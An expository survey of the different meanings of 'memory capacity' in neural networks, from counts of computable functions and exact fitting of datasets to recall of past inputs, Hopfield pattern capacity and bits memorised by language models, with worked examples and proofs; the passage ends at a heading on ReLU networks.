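# Definitions of memory capacity in neural networks: functions computed, data memorised and past inputs recalled

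## What memory capacity can mean for a neural network

Memory capacity is a measure of how much an artificial neural network can store, but researchers use the phrase for several different quantities. Learning theorists use it for the number of training examples a network can fit without error, or for the number of functions its design allows it to compute. People who study networks that process sequences use it for how well a network's present activity preserves earlier inputs. In research on associative memory, it means the number of patterns a network can restore from damaged copies. In recent work on language models, it means the number of bits of training data that a trained model retains. The same network can have a different capacity under each definition.

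### Units, weights and layers

A neural network consists of simple computing elements, called units or neurons, and the connections between them. Each connection has an adjustable number attached to it, its weight. A unit multiplies every input by the weight of the connection it arrives on, adds up the products, adds a constant of its own (the bias) and applies a fixed function to the total. For inputs $I_1, \dots, I_n$, weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and bias $w_0$, the output is

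$$O = f(w_0 + w_1 I_1 + \dots + w_n I_n).$$

The function $f$ is the activation function, and two are common in work on capacity. The threshold function gives 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise; a unit that uses it is a threshold unit. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, gives the total itself when that is positive and 0 otherwise, so $f(S) = \max(0, S)$. A ReLU unit therefore passes on the strength of a positive signal, while a threshold unit gives the same output for a total of 0.1 as for a total of 50. Vershynin (2020) points out in *Memory Capacity of Neural Networks with Threshold and ReLU Activations* that this loss of signal strength makes it harder to see how a network of threshold units could encode data.

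The numbers stored in a threshold unit can determine which logical function it computes. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and both weights are 1. With a bias of −1.5, the sum of the inputs and the bias is positive only when both inputs are 1, so the unit computes AND. Changing the bias to −0.5 makes it compute OR, with no change to the wiring. Pierre Baldi, in the textbook chapter *Basic Concepts* (2021), contrasts this with an ordinary logic gate, which has at best a frozen memory consisting of the list of inputs it maps to 1. A threshold unit's memory is adaptive because it is stored in the weights.

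Most networks arrange their units in layers, with connections running from each layer to the next. The architecture is this layout of units and connections before the weights have any values. Vershynin's illustration has three inputs, a layer of four units, a layer of two and a single output unit. That makes 3×4 + 4×2 + 2×1 = 22 connection weights, plus seven biases, one for each unit after the inputs. Choosing those 29 numbers turns the architecture into one particular network that computes one particular function. (In large networks the connections vastly outnumber the biases, and authors often leave the biases out of the count.)

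In a feedforward network signals run one way only. No path leads from a unit back to itself, and the output depends on the current input and the weights and on nothing else. A recurrent network has at least one loop, so that a unit's activity at one moment can affect its activity later. White, Lee and Sompolinsky (2004), in *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks*, work with about the simplest case, a linear network of $N$ units that receives one number $s(n)$ at each time step $n$:

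$$\mathbf{x}(n) = \mathbf{v}\,s(n) + \mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}(n-1) + \mathbf{z}(n).$$

Here $\mathbf{x}(n)$ lists the activities of all the units, $\mathbf{W}$ holds the weights between them, $\mathbf{v}$ holds the weights from the input, and $\mathbf{z}(n)$ is noise. Because the previous activity $\mathbf{x}(n-1)$ already contained all earlier inputs, an input from $k$ steps ago is still present in $\mathbf{x}(n)$ as the term $\mathbf{W}^k\mathbf{v}\,s(n-k)$. The recurrent weights have transformed it $k$ times, and all later inputs and noise have been added to it.

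### Weights and state

A recurrent network can store information in its weights and in its state, which is the current activity of its units. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1996), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, describe the activations that represent recent inputs as short-term memory and the slowly changing weights as long-term memory. During training, a learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, while the state continues to change with every input.

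Suppose a recurrent network has been trained to predict the next letter of English text. Its weights hold whatever it learned about English, such as the tendency of U to follow Q, how common words end, and perhaps some whole sentences from the training text. Its state holds something about the letters it has just read. Resetting the state to zero erases the information about those letters but doesn't change what the network learned about English.

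The division has exceptions. *Learning to Control Rapidly Changing Synaptic Connections* (2022) deals with Fast Weight Programmers, networks that learn to store short-term memory in their connection weights, which they keep changing as they run. Baldi suspects that brains need something similar, since neural activity alone probably does not hold the beginning of a long paragraph while someone reads the end. The usual definitions of memory capacity nevertheless assume a conventional network, whose weights stay fixed while it is in use.

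### Bits

Some definitions measure capacity in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, gives the example of a relay, a switch with two stable positions, which can store one bit. A bank of $N$ relays has $2^N$ possible joint positions and stores $N$ bits, because $\log_2 2^N = N$. Adding a relay doubles the number of positions but adds only one bit. Similarly, two punched cards have the square of one card's number of possible states, but the logarithm gives them twice the storage, as people expect. The same rule covers choices with more than two options, so a teletype symbol drawn from 32 equally likely ones carries five bits.

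If each of ten photographs can be labelled either 0 for a cat or 1 for a dog, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible labellings. *Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999) gives the general count, $2^N$ for $N$ points. If a fair coin decides each label, all 1,024 labellings are equally likely. Each well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the number still possible, so it takes ten questions to identify the labelling. By the same argument, $K$ random binary labels carry $K$ bits.

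The labels have to be random for this to hold. If they follow from the pictures by some rule, anyone who knows the rule can throw the list away. Uneven odds also lower the count. Shannon's general formula for the information in a random outcome, its entropy, is

$$H = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x),$$

and for a label that comes out as 1 nine times in ten this gives about 0.47 bits. A thousand such labels carry roughly 470 bits, where a thousand coin tosses carry the full thousand. Fair coin tosses are therefore the hardest labels to store, and also the cleanest test of storage. They contain no pattern for a network to pick up, so a feedforward network that reproduces them has nowhere to keep them but its weights.

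### Five quantities

**How many functions can the architecture compute?** The *expressive capacity* of a fixed architecture is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different input-output functions it can compute as its weights take every possible value. Weight settings that produce the same function count once. Baldi and Vershynin (2019) define this capacity in *The Capacity of Feedforward Neural Networks* for threshold units whose inputs are strings of 0s and 1s, which keeps the count finite. The logarithm gives the number of bits needed to specify one of these functions.

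**How many examples can a network fit?** The *memorisation capacity* is the largest $K$ such that, for any $K$ points that meet a stated condition and any labels on them, some setting of the weights gives $F(x_k) = y_k$ for $k = 1, \dots, K$. The condition excludes awkward arrangements of the points. A common one is general position, which in the plane means that no three points lie on one line. The definition covers all labellings because some are trivial to fit. If every label is 0, for example, a network that always outputs 0 fits any number of points. The definition requires only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

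**How much of the past can one recover from the state?** Feed a recurrent network a random sequence. For each delay $k$, fit a linear readout, which is a weighted sum of the units' current activities, to reproduce the input from $k$ steps ago as closely as possible. Score the result by

$$m(k) = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the best readout}}{\text{variance of the input}},$$

which is 1 for perfect recall and 0 for none. The *linear recall capacity*, usually written MC, is the sum of $m(k)$ over all delays. *Memory Determines Learning Direction* (2025) applies this definition to state space models, a class of sequence-processing networks. A related measure, the Fisher memory curve, does without a readout. For each $k$ it gives the sensitivity of the noisy state's probability distribution to a small change in the input $k$ steps ago.

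**How many patterns can a network restore?** An associative memory is a network that completes damaged patterns. In the best-known kind, the Hopfield network, each stored pattern is a resting point, meaning that the units' activities stop changing once they match it. Recall starts from a partial or noisy version of a pattern, and the units update one another until their activity settles, ideally on the original. *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns* (2026) defines the *pattern capacity* as the largest number of stored patterns for which this recall still works. Recall uses both places of storage, since the weights hold the patterns and the state holds the cue and then the answer.

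*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) defines a network's capacity as the largest number of bits it can store about any dataset. The number of *stored bits* is how much shorter the shortest description of the training data becomes when someone who already knows the general distribution the data came from can also consult the trained model. Assuming knowledge of the general distribution keeps the model's general abilities out of the count. For example, a language model trained on a sentence that gives the value of $2^{100}$ might later produce the right number because it can do arithmetic, and Morris and colleagues do not want to call that memorisation. Purely random training data avoids this problem because it contains nothing general to learn.

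### One name for several of them

A reported memory capacity of 100 could mean $2^{100}$ functions, 100 examples with arbitrary labels, recall scores that add up to 100, 100 restorable patterns or 100 bits. The context usually makes the meaning clear, but not always at first sight. In *Memory Capacity of Recurrent Neural Networks with Matrix Representation*, Renanse, Sharma and Chandra (2021) present the first three definitions together and call each one memory capacity, though they regard fitting examples as the strongest notion. Baldi and Vershynin, whose count of functions they cite, had called that count simply "capacity". A year after the paper with Baldi, Vershynin used "memory capacity" for fitting examples and "expressive capacity" for the count of functions.

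More specific names have not helped much, because they also have more than one meaning. "Memorization capacity" means the exact fitting of examples in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024), a theoretical paper on the architecture behind most language models. Morris and colleagues use the same term for the bits in a trained model. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) surveys the "storage capacity" of supervised networks in one paragraph and that of associative memories in the next. White and colleagues use "capacity" for two measures of the same recall curve, the total under $m(k)$ and the delay at which $m(k)$ first drops below one half. Baldi's textbook advice is to specify the kind of capacity unless the context makes it clear. The left-hand column below gives each of the five kinds its own name.

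| Distinct name | Where the network holds it | What papers call it |
|---|---|---|
| Expressive capacity | Weights | Baldi and Vershynin: capacity, cardinal capacity. Renanse and colleagues: memory capacity |
| Memorisation capacity | Weights | Vershynin: memory capacity. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*: memorization capacity |
| Linear recall capacity | State | *Memory Determines Learning Direction*: memory capacity, MC. White and colleagues: storage capacity |
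| Pattern capacity | Weights, with the state as cue and answer | *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns*: memory capacity. *Factual recall in linear associative memories*: storage capacity |
| Stored bits | Weights | Morris and colleagues: capacity, memorization capacity |

*Cyclic perturbations encode memories in trained neural networks without loss of performance* (November 2026) describes a form of memory that fits none of these rows. The network stores the amplitude of a repeated disturbance as the distance it can move along the path of that disturbance before it leaves the region where its error stays low. Capacity in this sense depends on the shape of that region, and nobody yet knows how many separate amplitudes a network can hold.

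## Capacity as the number of functions a network can compute

Two settings of a network's weights can differ in every number and still produce the same output for every input. Doubling the bias and all the weights of a threshold unit has no effect on its output, because the sign of the total stays the same. Nor does it matter if two units in the same hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the outputs) trade places and take their connections with them. Expressive capacity treats all such settings as one. Baldi and Vershynin write $A(n_1,\dots,n_L)$ for a layered architecture with $n_1$ inputs, $n_L$ outputs and threshold units throughout, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. With $T(n_1,\dots,n_L)$ for the set of functions that such an architecture can compute on binary inputs, its capacity is

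$$C(n_1,\dots,n_L) = \log_2 |T(n_1,\dots,n_L)|.$$

Their reason for counting functions has to do with storage. They describe learning as a transfer of information from the training data to the weights, which ends with the selection of one function from the set $T$, or about $C$ bits. A real-valued weight could hold endless digits, but nobody can detect from outside any digits that leave the function unchanged. An architecture with $W$ weights can therefore store at most $C/W$ bits per weight on average, and more precise hardware does not raise that limit. (The limit applies to what the network's behaviour can reveal. Someone who opened the file could still read a message hidden in the last digits of the weights.)

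Baldi and Vershynin use "functional capacity" for a complete description of the functions an architecture can compute, and "cardinal capacity" for the number of those functions. The complete description is easy for linear networks. If the narrowest hidden layer has $p$ units, the network can compute exactly the linear maps of rank at most $p$. They would have preferred a complete description for threshold networks too, but could list only scattered facts, such as that a hidden layer of $2^n$ units is enough to compute every Boolean function of $n$ inputs. They therefore studied cardinal capacity, which they could estimate for almost any layered architecture.

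### A single threshold unit

Two binary inputs have four possible combinations of values, so there are $2^4 = 16$ Boolean functions of them. One threshold unit can compute 14 of these, all except XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and its negation. Computing either would require a straight line that separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair, and no such line exists. The unit's capacity is $\log_2 14 \approx 3.81$ bits.

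The number 14 also comes out of a geometric argument that works for any number of inputs. The bias and the two weights are three numbers, so each setting is a point in three-dimensional space. For each input pair there is a plane of settings at which the unit's total is exactly zero, and crossing that plane flips the output for that pair alone. The four planes cut the space into regions. Anthony (2026), in *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions*, calls these regions chambers. All the settings inside one chamber give the same function, and different chambers give different functions, so counting functions amounts to counting chambers. For a unit with $n$ inputs that only ever receives inputs from a finite set $S$, the number of chambers is at most

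$$2\sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{|S|-1}{k}.$$

With $n=2$ and $|S|=4$, this gives $2(1+3+3)=14$. For $n \ge 4$, the expression is at most $|S|^n$. There are $2^n$ binary inputs in total, so the capacity of one unit is at most $\log_2\left((2^n)^n\right) = n^2$ bits.

A lower bound comes from building functions one input at a time. Suppose a threshold function of $n-1$ inputs is given one more input. The new input's weight has no effect when that input is 0 and acts as an extra bias when it is 1. As this bias rises from very negative to very positive, the outputs for the $2^{n-1}$ input patterns with the new input at 1 switch from 0 to 1 one after another (a tiny adjustment of the other weights prevents ties), which gives $2^{n-1}+1$ different functions. Adding the $n$th input therefore contributes at least $n-1$ bits, and the total is at least $(n-1)+(n-2)+\dots+1 = n(n-1)/2$.

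For 100 inputs, these arguments place the capacity between 4,950 and 10,000 bits. Zuev showed in 1989 that the upper figure is the right one to leading order, and Kahn, Komlós and Szemerédi later narrowed the uncertainty to a term proportional to $n$. Xie (2026), in *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval*, removed almost all of what remained by proving that

$$C(n,1) = n^2 - \log_2(n!) + 1 + O(n^{-99}).$$

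At $n=100$ the main terms come to about 9,476 bits, or 94 bits for each of the unit's 101 adjustable numbers. A count of $2^{9476}$ is a tiny fraction of the $2^{2^{100}}$ Boolean functions of 100 inputs. Xie also reports that a large language model proved a weaker version of the result, which shows that the error in the count of functions vanishes without giving a rate.

*On Neuronal Capacity* (Baldi and Vershynin, 2018) covers how capacity changes for several kinds of unit. If every weight must be −1 or 1, the capacity falls from about $n^2$ bits to about $n$. For an odd number of inputs and no bias, each of the $2^n$ choices of signs gives a different function, so the capacity is exactly one bit per weight. Requiring all weights to be positive reduces the capacity far less. Without a bias, each of the $2^n$ sign patterns accounts for an equal share of the functions, so keeping only one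 pattern loses $n$ bits out of roughly $n^2$.

A ReLU unit needs a threshold unit after it because its output isn't binary. Changing the second unit's bias shifts the dividing plane across the input points, and the function changes each time the plane passes a point. This adds $n-1$ bits, which is again minor. Letting a unit use products of up to $d$ inputs, as well as single inputs, increases capacity more. The unit's capacity then grows as $n^{d+1}/d!$, but it also has about $n^d/d!$ coefficients, so it still averages about $n$ bits per coefficient.

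### Layers and bottlenecks

For layered networks, the main theorem of Baldi and Vershynin is

$$C(n_1,\dots,n_L) \asymp \sum_{k=1}^{L-1} m_k\, n_k\, n_{k+1},$$

where $m_k = \min(n_1,\dots,n_k)$ is the size of the smallest of the first $k$ layers. The sign $\asymp$ means that the two sides agree up to constant factors, which do not depend on the number of layers or their sizes. As an upper bound the sum holds as it stands, with no unknown factor, provided every layer before the output has at least four units.

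The upper bound follows from the limit for a single unit. Once the weights are fixed, each layer's activity depends only on the activity of the layer before, so a layer cannot have more activity patterns than any earlier layer. Layer $k$ therefore has at most $2^{m_k}$ patterns, which may be fewer than the $2^{n_k}$ combinations its $n_k$ units could otherwise take. On a set $S$ of $2^{m_k}$ patterns, a unit in layer $k+1$ can compute at most $|S|^{n_k}$ threshold functions, so its capacity is at most $m_k n_k$ bits. Adding up the bits for all $n_{k+1}$ units in layer $k+1$, and then for all the layers, gives the formula.

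The architecture (100, 100, 1) has 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output. The hidden layer contributes at most $100 \times 100 \times 100 = 1{,}000{,}000$ bits and the output unit at most $100 \times 100 \times 1 = 10{,}000$. The total is at most 1.01 million bits for 10,100 weights, or 100 bits per weight. In general, $m_k$ never exceeds the number of inputs $n_1$, so any architecture that meets the four-unit condition has a capacity of at most $n_1 W$, or $n_1$ bits per weight. Architectures whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input come within a constant factor of this bound.

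A narrow layer, or bottleneck, lowers the capacity of every layer after it. The formula gives 2.01 million bits for a (100, 100, 100, 1) network, but only 111,000 if the first hidden layer is reduced to ten units. Part of the loss comes from having fewer weights, but the output unit also loses capacity, even though it still has 100 inputs. The ten units can pass on only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ patterns, so the 100 units after them can produce at most 1,024 patterns. With so few patterns, the output unit's capacity is limited to 1,000 bits, down from 10,000.

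### Why the count cannot be much smaller

The upper bound is the sum of the units' individual capacities. A hidden layer of $m$ units with $n$ inputs each can compute about $2^{n^2m}$ different maps, but a single output unit might turn many of those maps into the same final function. To show that a network's capacity reaches the order of magnitude of the upper bound, one has to rule out massive duplication of this kind.

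Baldi and Vershynin get round this with a technique they call multiplexing. They reserve $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ of the input bits as an address. Each hidden unit computes its own threshold function of the remaining inputs, but outputs 0 unless the address is its own. A single threshold unit can do both. The output unit computes the OR of the hidden units. Setting the address to 37 makes the network output the function of hidden unit 37, so any difference between the functions in two hidden layers changes the function the network computes. The only drawback is that each hidden unit's own function has $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ fewer inputs.

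Multiplexing suffices for one hidden layer. With two, the activity patterns that reach the second hidden layer may be arranged so that threshold units can separate them in only a few ways. Baldi and Vershynin therefore construct a first layer that rearranges the patterns, a step they call enrichment. This layer splits the input into short blocks and assigns one unit to each possible value of each block. A two-bit block, for example, becomes four units, exactly one of which is active. A threshold unit in the next layer can then weight the four values separately and so compute XOR of the two original bits, which it could not do from the bits themselves. For deeper networks, they stack three-layer modules so that each starts one layer after the previous one. Extra address bits select the module whose result reaches the output. Stacking widens each layer by a factor of at most six, regardless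 of the number of layers.

The theorem requires each layer $j$ to satisfy $n_j > 18\log_2(L n_k)$ for every later layer $k$. Some condition of this kind is unavoidable, because with five inputs and one output there are only $2^{32}$ functions, so the capacity cannot exceed 32 bits even if the hidden layers have millions of units. The (100, 100, 1) network is too small for the theorem, since its input layer would need at least 149 units, but multiplexing works for it directly. Seven address bits can label the 100 hidden units, which leaves 93 inputs, and a unit with 93 inputs has a capacity of at least $93 \times 92/2 = 4{,}278$ bits. The network's capacity is therefore at least 427,800 bits, or 42 per weight. If Xie's formula is accurate at 93 inputs, the same construction gives about 817,000 bits, not far below the upper bound of 1.01 million.

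A computer that stores each weight in 32 bits cannot reach even the lower figure. The network has 10,201 weights and biases, which at 32 bits each have $2^{326{,}432}$ possible settings and so can produce at most that many functions, while real-valued weights give at least $2^{427{,}800}$. The ceiling of $C/W$ is more fundamental, as Baldi and Vershynin maintain, but for a network with a hundred inputs or more, the precision of the weights will often be the tighter limit in practice. Researchers have measured far fewer bits per parameter in trained language models than either limit allows.

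### Recurrent networks, and shallow against deep

In a fully connected recurrent network of $N$ threshold units, every unit receives the activity of all $N$. Each unit can compute about $2^{N^2}$ functions, and the units have separate weights, so the capacity is about $N^3$ bits. This result, from a 2018 paper by Baldi and Vershynin, depends on treating two networks as computing the same function if they go through the same sequence of states from every starting state. When all the units update together, the first step from every starting state determines each unit's function, so different choices of the $N$ functions always give networks that compute different functions. A network of 100 units has 10,000 weights and a capacity of roughly a million bits, again about 100 bits per weight.

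Baldi and Vershynin's finding about depth surprised some readers of the time, who held that deep networks are powerful because they can compute more functions. For a given number of units, the formula points the other way. Dividing $N$ units equally into $L$ layers gives a capacity of about $N^3/L^2$, which falls as layers are added. If nothing but $N$ is fixed, the best choice has no hidden layer at all: two thirds of the units serve as inputs and one third as outputs, for a capacity of about $4N^3/27$. (The paper prints the factor as 4/9, an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect the argument.)

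Fixing the number of inputs as well is more realistic. With 100 inputs and 400 units in total, the architecture with the highest capacity under the formula is (100, 200, 100), at 4 million bits. Arranging the 300 non-input units in six layers of 50 instead gives 1.125 million bits.

But much of that gap arises because the wide network has 40,000 weights and the deep one has 17,500. When Baldi and Vershynin compare architectures with equal numbers of weights and no layer narrower than the input, shallow and deep networks both have a capacity of about $n_1W$, so depth makes little difference. The result therefore shows that a fixed number of units allows more connections when the layers are wide, and that narrow layers waste some of the connections they have. Most engineers fix the number of parameters rather than the number of units, so they would gain little capacity by choosing a shallow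 network.

They also argue that deep networks compute fewer but more interesting functions, and suggest that this effect, which they call structural regularisation, partly explains why deep networks often avoid overfitting (fitting chance features of the training data). The effect is easiest to see in a network with two real-valued inputs. Each unit in the first hidden layer draws a line across the plane, and 100 lines make at most 5,051 regions. The network's output is constant on each region, whatever the later layers do. A single output unit connected directly to the hidden layer can label those regions in at most about $2^{1{,}230}$ of the $2^{5{,}051}$ possible ways. Adding layers between the two would allow more complicated labellings, but a deep network with the same number of weights has a smaller first layer and so fewer regions to label.

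Eldan and Shamir also found functions that a three-layer network of moderate size can compute but a two-layer network cannot, unless its hidden layer is exponentially large. This supports the claim that depth changes which functions a network can compute. It is more of a conjecture that the functions that remain are the useful ones, and a count that gives every function equal weight can't settle it.

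### Limits of the count

The definition extends to other networks as long as the inputs come from a finite set and the output units are threshold units. A preliminary analysis by Baldi and Vershynin suggested that the same formula holds for activation functions made of a moderate number of flat steps. In 2019 they conjectured that it also essentially holds with ReLU units in the hidden layers, but they had proved this only for a single unit.

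Weight sharing has a much larger effect on capacity. In a convolutional layer, which applies one small grid of weights at every position of an image, every unit computes the same function of its own patch. A five-by-five grid has 25 weights, so the layer's capacity is at most $25^2 = 625$ bits, however many units it contains.

Capacity puts only a weak limit on how well a network can match a particular target function. Suppose the shortest description of the target takes $D$ bits, where $D > C$. One could describe the target by naming the network's best approximation, which takes $C$ bits, and then listing the inputs on which it is wrong, at $n$ bits each. That description cannot be shorter than $D$ bits, so the network must make at least about $(D-C)/n$ errors. For the (100, 100, 1) network, a target that takes 1.51 million bits to describe forces about 5,000 errors. But the network has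 $2^{100}$ possible inputs, so all of these errors could go unnoticed.

The function count also does not determine how many training examples a network can fit. In *A theory of capacity and sparse neural encoding*, Baldi and Vershynin (2021) call this count the synaptic view of capacity (synapses are the brain's counterpart of weights) and also consider several measures based on data. One is the training capacity, the largest training set that a system can fit with a given probability and error rate when the examples come from a stated distribution. The two measures can move in opposite directions. If the label 1 is rare, there are fewer functions to choose from, yet a threshold unit can fit more examples. With evenly mixed random labels, the unit can fit a number of random points of the order of its number of inputs $n$. They estimate that it can fit ten times $n$ if no more than about 2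 per cent of the labels are 1.

Recent work on single units connects the two views more directly. In 2018, Baldi and Vershynin explained the figure of $n^2$ bits as $n$ examples of $n$ bits each, which together would determine a threshold function. Anthony shows that the smallest number of labelled examples that rule out every other threshold function equals the number of flat faces on the function's chamber. This number is never below $n+1$ and averages at most $2n$. Xie then proved that for large $n$ the average is very close to $2n$, about twice the number in the 2018 explanation. For a unit with 100 inputs, about 200 well-chosen examples are therefore typically enough to determine its output on all $2^{100}$ input patterns.

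Training may not find every function that is counted. *On Neuronal Capacity* describes the measure as only a first step towards knowing what a system can learn, and offers no result about learning algorithms. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports which of 65,536 Boolean functions each of 4,096 small recurrent networks could learn. Most of the networks computed only a few of the functions perfectly, while some learned nearly all of them. A network's layout may still be able to compute a function that the network failed to learn, so these results give a lower bound on expressive capacity.

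Finally, the number of functions a network can compute doesn't measure how well it recalls past inputs. The $N^3$ result for recurrent networks covers whole sequences of states, but each sequence follows from a starting state with no further input. Capacity in this sense measures how much the weights can determine about the network's behaviour, and a network with a million bits of it might still lose all information about its starting state after one step.

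## Capacity as the largest dataset a network can fit exactly

A training set specifies a network's output at a limited number of points and leaves it free everywhere else. Memorisation capacity is the largest number $K$ of such points $x_1,\dots,x_K$ that an architecture can always fit, whatever their labels $y_1,\dots,y_K$. Vershynin asks for this only when the set of points is "general", a condition that each theorem has to spell out. (If one may instead pick a convenient set of points, the largest $K$ is the VC dimension, which is never smaller.)

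The condition on the points can change the capacity even for a single threshold unit with two inputs. Such a unit can fit any of the eight possible labellings of three points, provided the points do not lie on one line. It cannot fit every labelling of any four points, so its capacity for points in general position is 3. If the points only have to be distinct, the capacity drops to 2, because the unit cannot fit three points on a line labelled 0, 1, 0 in that order. With $n$ inputs, general position means that no $n+1$ points share a hyperplane, the flat surface that corresponds to a line in the plane. The unit's capacity is then $n+1$, one point for each weight and one for the bias.

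### Baum's construction and his question

In 1988 Eric Baum showed that one hidden layer of $m$ threshold units on $n$ inputs can fit about $nm$ points in general position. His construction gives each unit its own batch of $n$ points. Any $n$ points lie on a hyperplane, and general position guarantees that this hyperplane misses all the other points.

One construction uses this by placing the boundaries of two hidden units just on either side of the hyperplane through $n$ points labelled 1. Subtracting one unit's output from the other's gives 1 in the thin slab between the boundaries and 0 elsewhere, and the slab contains only those $n$ points. The output unit adds up the results from all the slabs. Only points with the rarer label need slabs, and they make up at most half of the data. The $m$ units form $m/2$ slabs, which hold $nm/2$ points, enough for a dataset of $nm$ points. A network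 with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units can therefore fit 10,000 points, about one for each connection.

Baum then asked whether a deeper network could fit $K$ points with only about $\sqrt{K}$ hidden units in total. This is a natural guess because two neighbouring layers of $\sqrt{K}$ units have $K$ connections between them. A single hidden layer of that size can fit far fewer than $K$ points when $K$ is large. For example, with 100 inputs and a million points, 1,000 hidden units in one layer can fit only about 100,000 of them.

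The question stayed open for three decades. Part of the difficulty, as Mitchison and Durbin pointed out in 1989, is that the capacity of a multilayer network can differ between two sets of points even when both are in general position. A single unit allows the same number of labellings for every set of $K$ points in general position, but no such common count exists for two layers.

General position is also too weak a condition for what Baum wanted. Baum himself found sets of $K$ points for which any threshold network needs at least $K/n$ units in its first hidden layer, as Rajput, Papailiopoulos and colleagues (2021) recall in *An Exponential Improvement on the Memorization Capacity of Deep Threshold Networks*. One example uses points along the curve $(t, t^2, \dots, t^n)$, which are in general position, with labels that alternate between 0 and 1. If two neighbouring points produce the same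 pattern in the first hidden layer, the network gives them the same output. The hyperplane of some first-layer unit must therefore cross the curve in each of the $K-1$ gaps between neighbours, and no hyperplane crosses the curve more than $n$ times. A million such points with 100 inputs need 10,000 units in the first layer alone, ten times the total that Baum hoped for.

### Why threshold networks need separated data

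Points on a straight line are even harder to fit. The boundaries of $m$ threshold units in the first hidden layer cut the line into at most $m+1$ segments. All points in a segment produce the same pattern in that layer, so the network gives them the same output. A network therefore needs at least $K-1$ units in its first hidden layer to fit $K$ points with alternating labels along the line, however large the rest of the network is.

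These examples are hard because the points are crowded. Among a million points on a line of length 2, some neighbours are at most about two millionths apart. A result that uses far fewer than $K$ units has to exclude such data, and Vershynin does so by requiring a minimum distance between points.

The theorem concerns a network with hidden layers of $n_2,\dots,n_L$ units and one threshold unit as its output. The hidden units may be threshold units, ReLU units or a mixture. Write $n_{\min}$ and $n_{\max}$ for the sizes of the smallest and largest hidden layers. The points must be unit vectors, meaning that they lie at distance 1 from the origin, and every two of them must satisfy

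$$\|x_i - x_j\| \ge C\sqrt{\frac{\log\log n_{\max}}{\log n_{\min}}}.$$

The network can then fit any labels on $K$ such points if

$$W = n_3n_4 + \dots + n_{L-1}n_L \ge C K\log^5 K,$$

and if neither $K$ nor $n_{\max}$ exceeds $\exp(c\,n_{\min}^{1/5})$. The letters $C$ and $c$ stand for fixed constants. $W$ is the number of deep connections, which leaves out the connections into the first two hidden layers. The final condition rules out extremely narrow layers.

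Up to logarithmic factors, the capacity for separated data is therefore at least the number of deep connections, whatever the depth. These factors are large, though. For a million points, $\log^5 K$ is about 500,000, and the condition on narrow layers requires a number of units on that order in every hidden layer. The required distance between points also shrinks very slowly as the layers widen. Without the constant, it is 0.53 for layers of 1,000 units and 0.44 for layers of a million, while two random unit vectors in a high-dimensional space are about 1.41 apart. The theorem shows how capacity grows with the number of connections, but it does not give a useful size for a practical network.

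### How the proof works

The first two hidden layers spread the data out. Their weights are random, and their thresholds are so high that each unit is active for only a small fraction of inputs. In a layer of 10,000 units where each is active one time in 100, an input activates about 100 units. Two unrelated inputs have about one active unit in common, so their activity patterns are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.01 between them.

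Nearby data points tend to activate the same units, and a high threshold weakens this tendency. If two points are a distance $\delta$ apart and the threshold is $b$, the proportion of one point's active units that are also active for the other is at most about $2\exp(-b^2\delta^2/8)$. The proof uses the minimum distance between data points at this step. After the first layer, the patterns still overlap somewhat more than they would by chance. The second layer reduces the overlap to roughly the chance level, a cosine of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ for layers of $n$ units.

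Once the patterns $v_1,\dots,v_K$ are nearly perpendicular, a simple formula gives weights that fit the labels:

$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \pm\, y_i v_i,$$

with the signs chosen at random. Scale the patterns to length 1, and suppose the network receives point $k$. Its own pattern contributes $+1$ or $-1$ to the weighted sum if the label is 1, and nothing if the label is 0. The other patterns add noise whose mean square is of order $K/n$, since each overlap is tiny and the random signs prevent the overlaps from accumulating. If $K$ is much smaller than $n$, the total lies close to $\pm 1$ for one label and close to 0 for the other. Two threshold units can read off the answer, one for totals above ½ and one for totals below −½.

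This fits roughly as many points as the layer has units, still far fewer than the number of connections. To reach that number, Vershynin divides the data into batches, as Baum did. Suppose the layer with the nearly perpendicular patterns has $d$ units and the next layer has $r$. Each of the $r$ units fits a batch of about $d$ points, with every label outside that batch set to 0. Adding up their outputs fits about $dr$ points, one for each connection between the two layers. With $d$ and $r$ both near $\sqrt{K}$, the answer to Baum's question is yes for separated data, apart from the logarithmic factors.

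For deeper networks, Vershynin stacks such modules, much as in the proof about counting functions. Depth therefore does not increase how much a network can memorise with a given number of connections. Vershynin adds that the usual training methods do not seem to produce anything like this stacking, so depth may still matter in practice.

Rajput and colleagues greatly reduced the number of units needed to fit closely spaced data. For points at least $\delta$ apart, Vershynin's construction needs about $e^{1/\delta^2} + \sqrt{K}$ units, and theirs needs about $1/\delta + \sqrt{K}$. At $\delta = 0.1$, the first term falls from about $10^{43}$ to 10. They also dropped the requirement that the points be unit vectors.

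Their first layer has a more modest task, which is to give every point a different binary code. If two points are at an angle $\delta$ as seen from the origin, a random hyperplane through the origin separates them with probability at least $\delta/2\pi$. With $m$ hyperplanes, the chance that some pair remains unseparated is at most

$$\binom{K}{2}\left(1-\frac{\delta}{2\pi}\right)^m.$$

For a million points at angles of at least 0.1 radians, this falls below 1 at about 1,680 hyperplanes, so some choice of 1,680 units gives all the points different codes. Later layers shorten the codes and attach the labels. Rajput and colleagues also proved that some separated datasets need about $1/\sqrt{\delta}$ units in the first layer, which leaves a gap between this lower bound and the $1/\delta$ their construction uses.

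### ReLU networks

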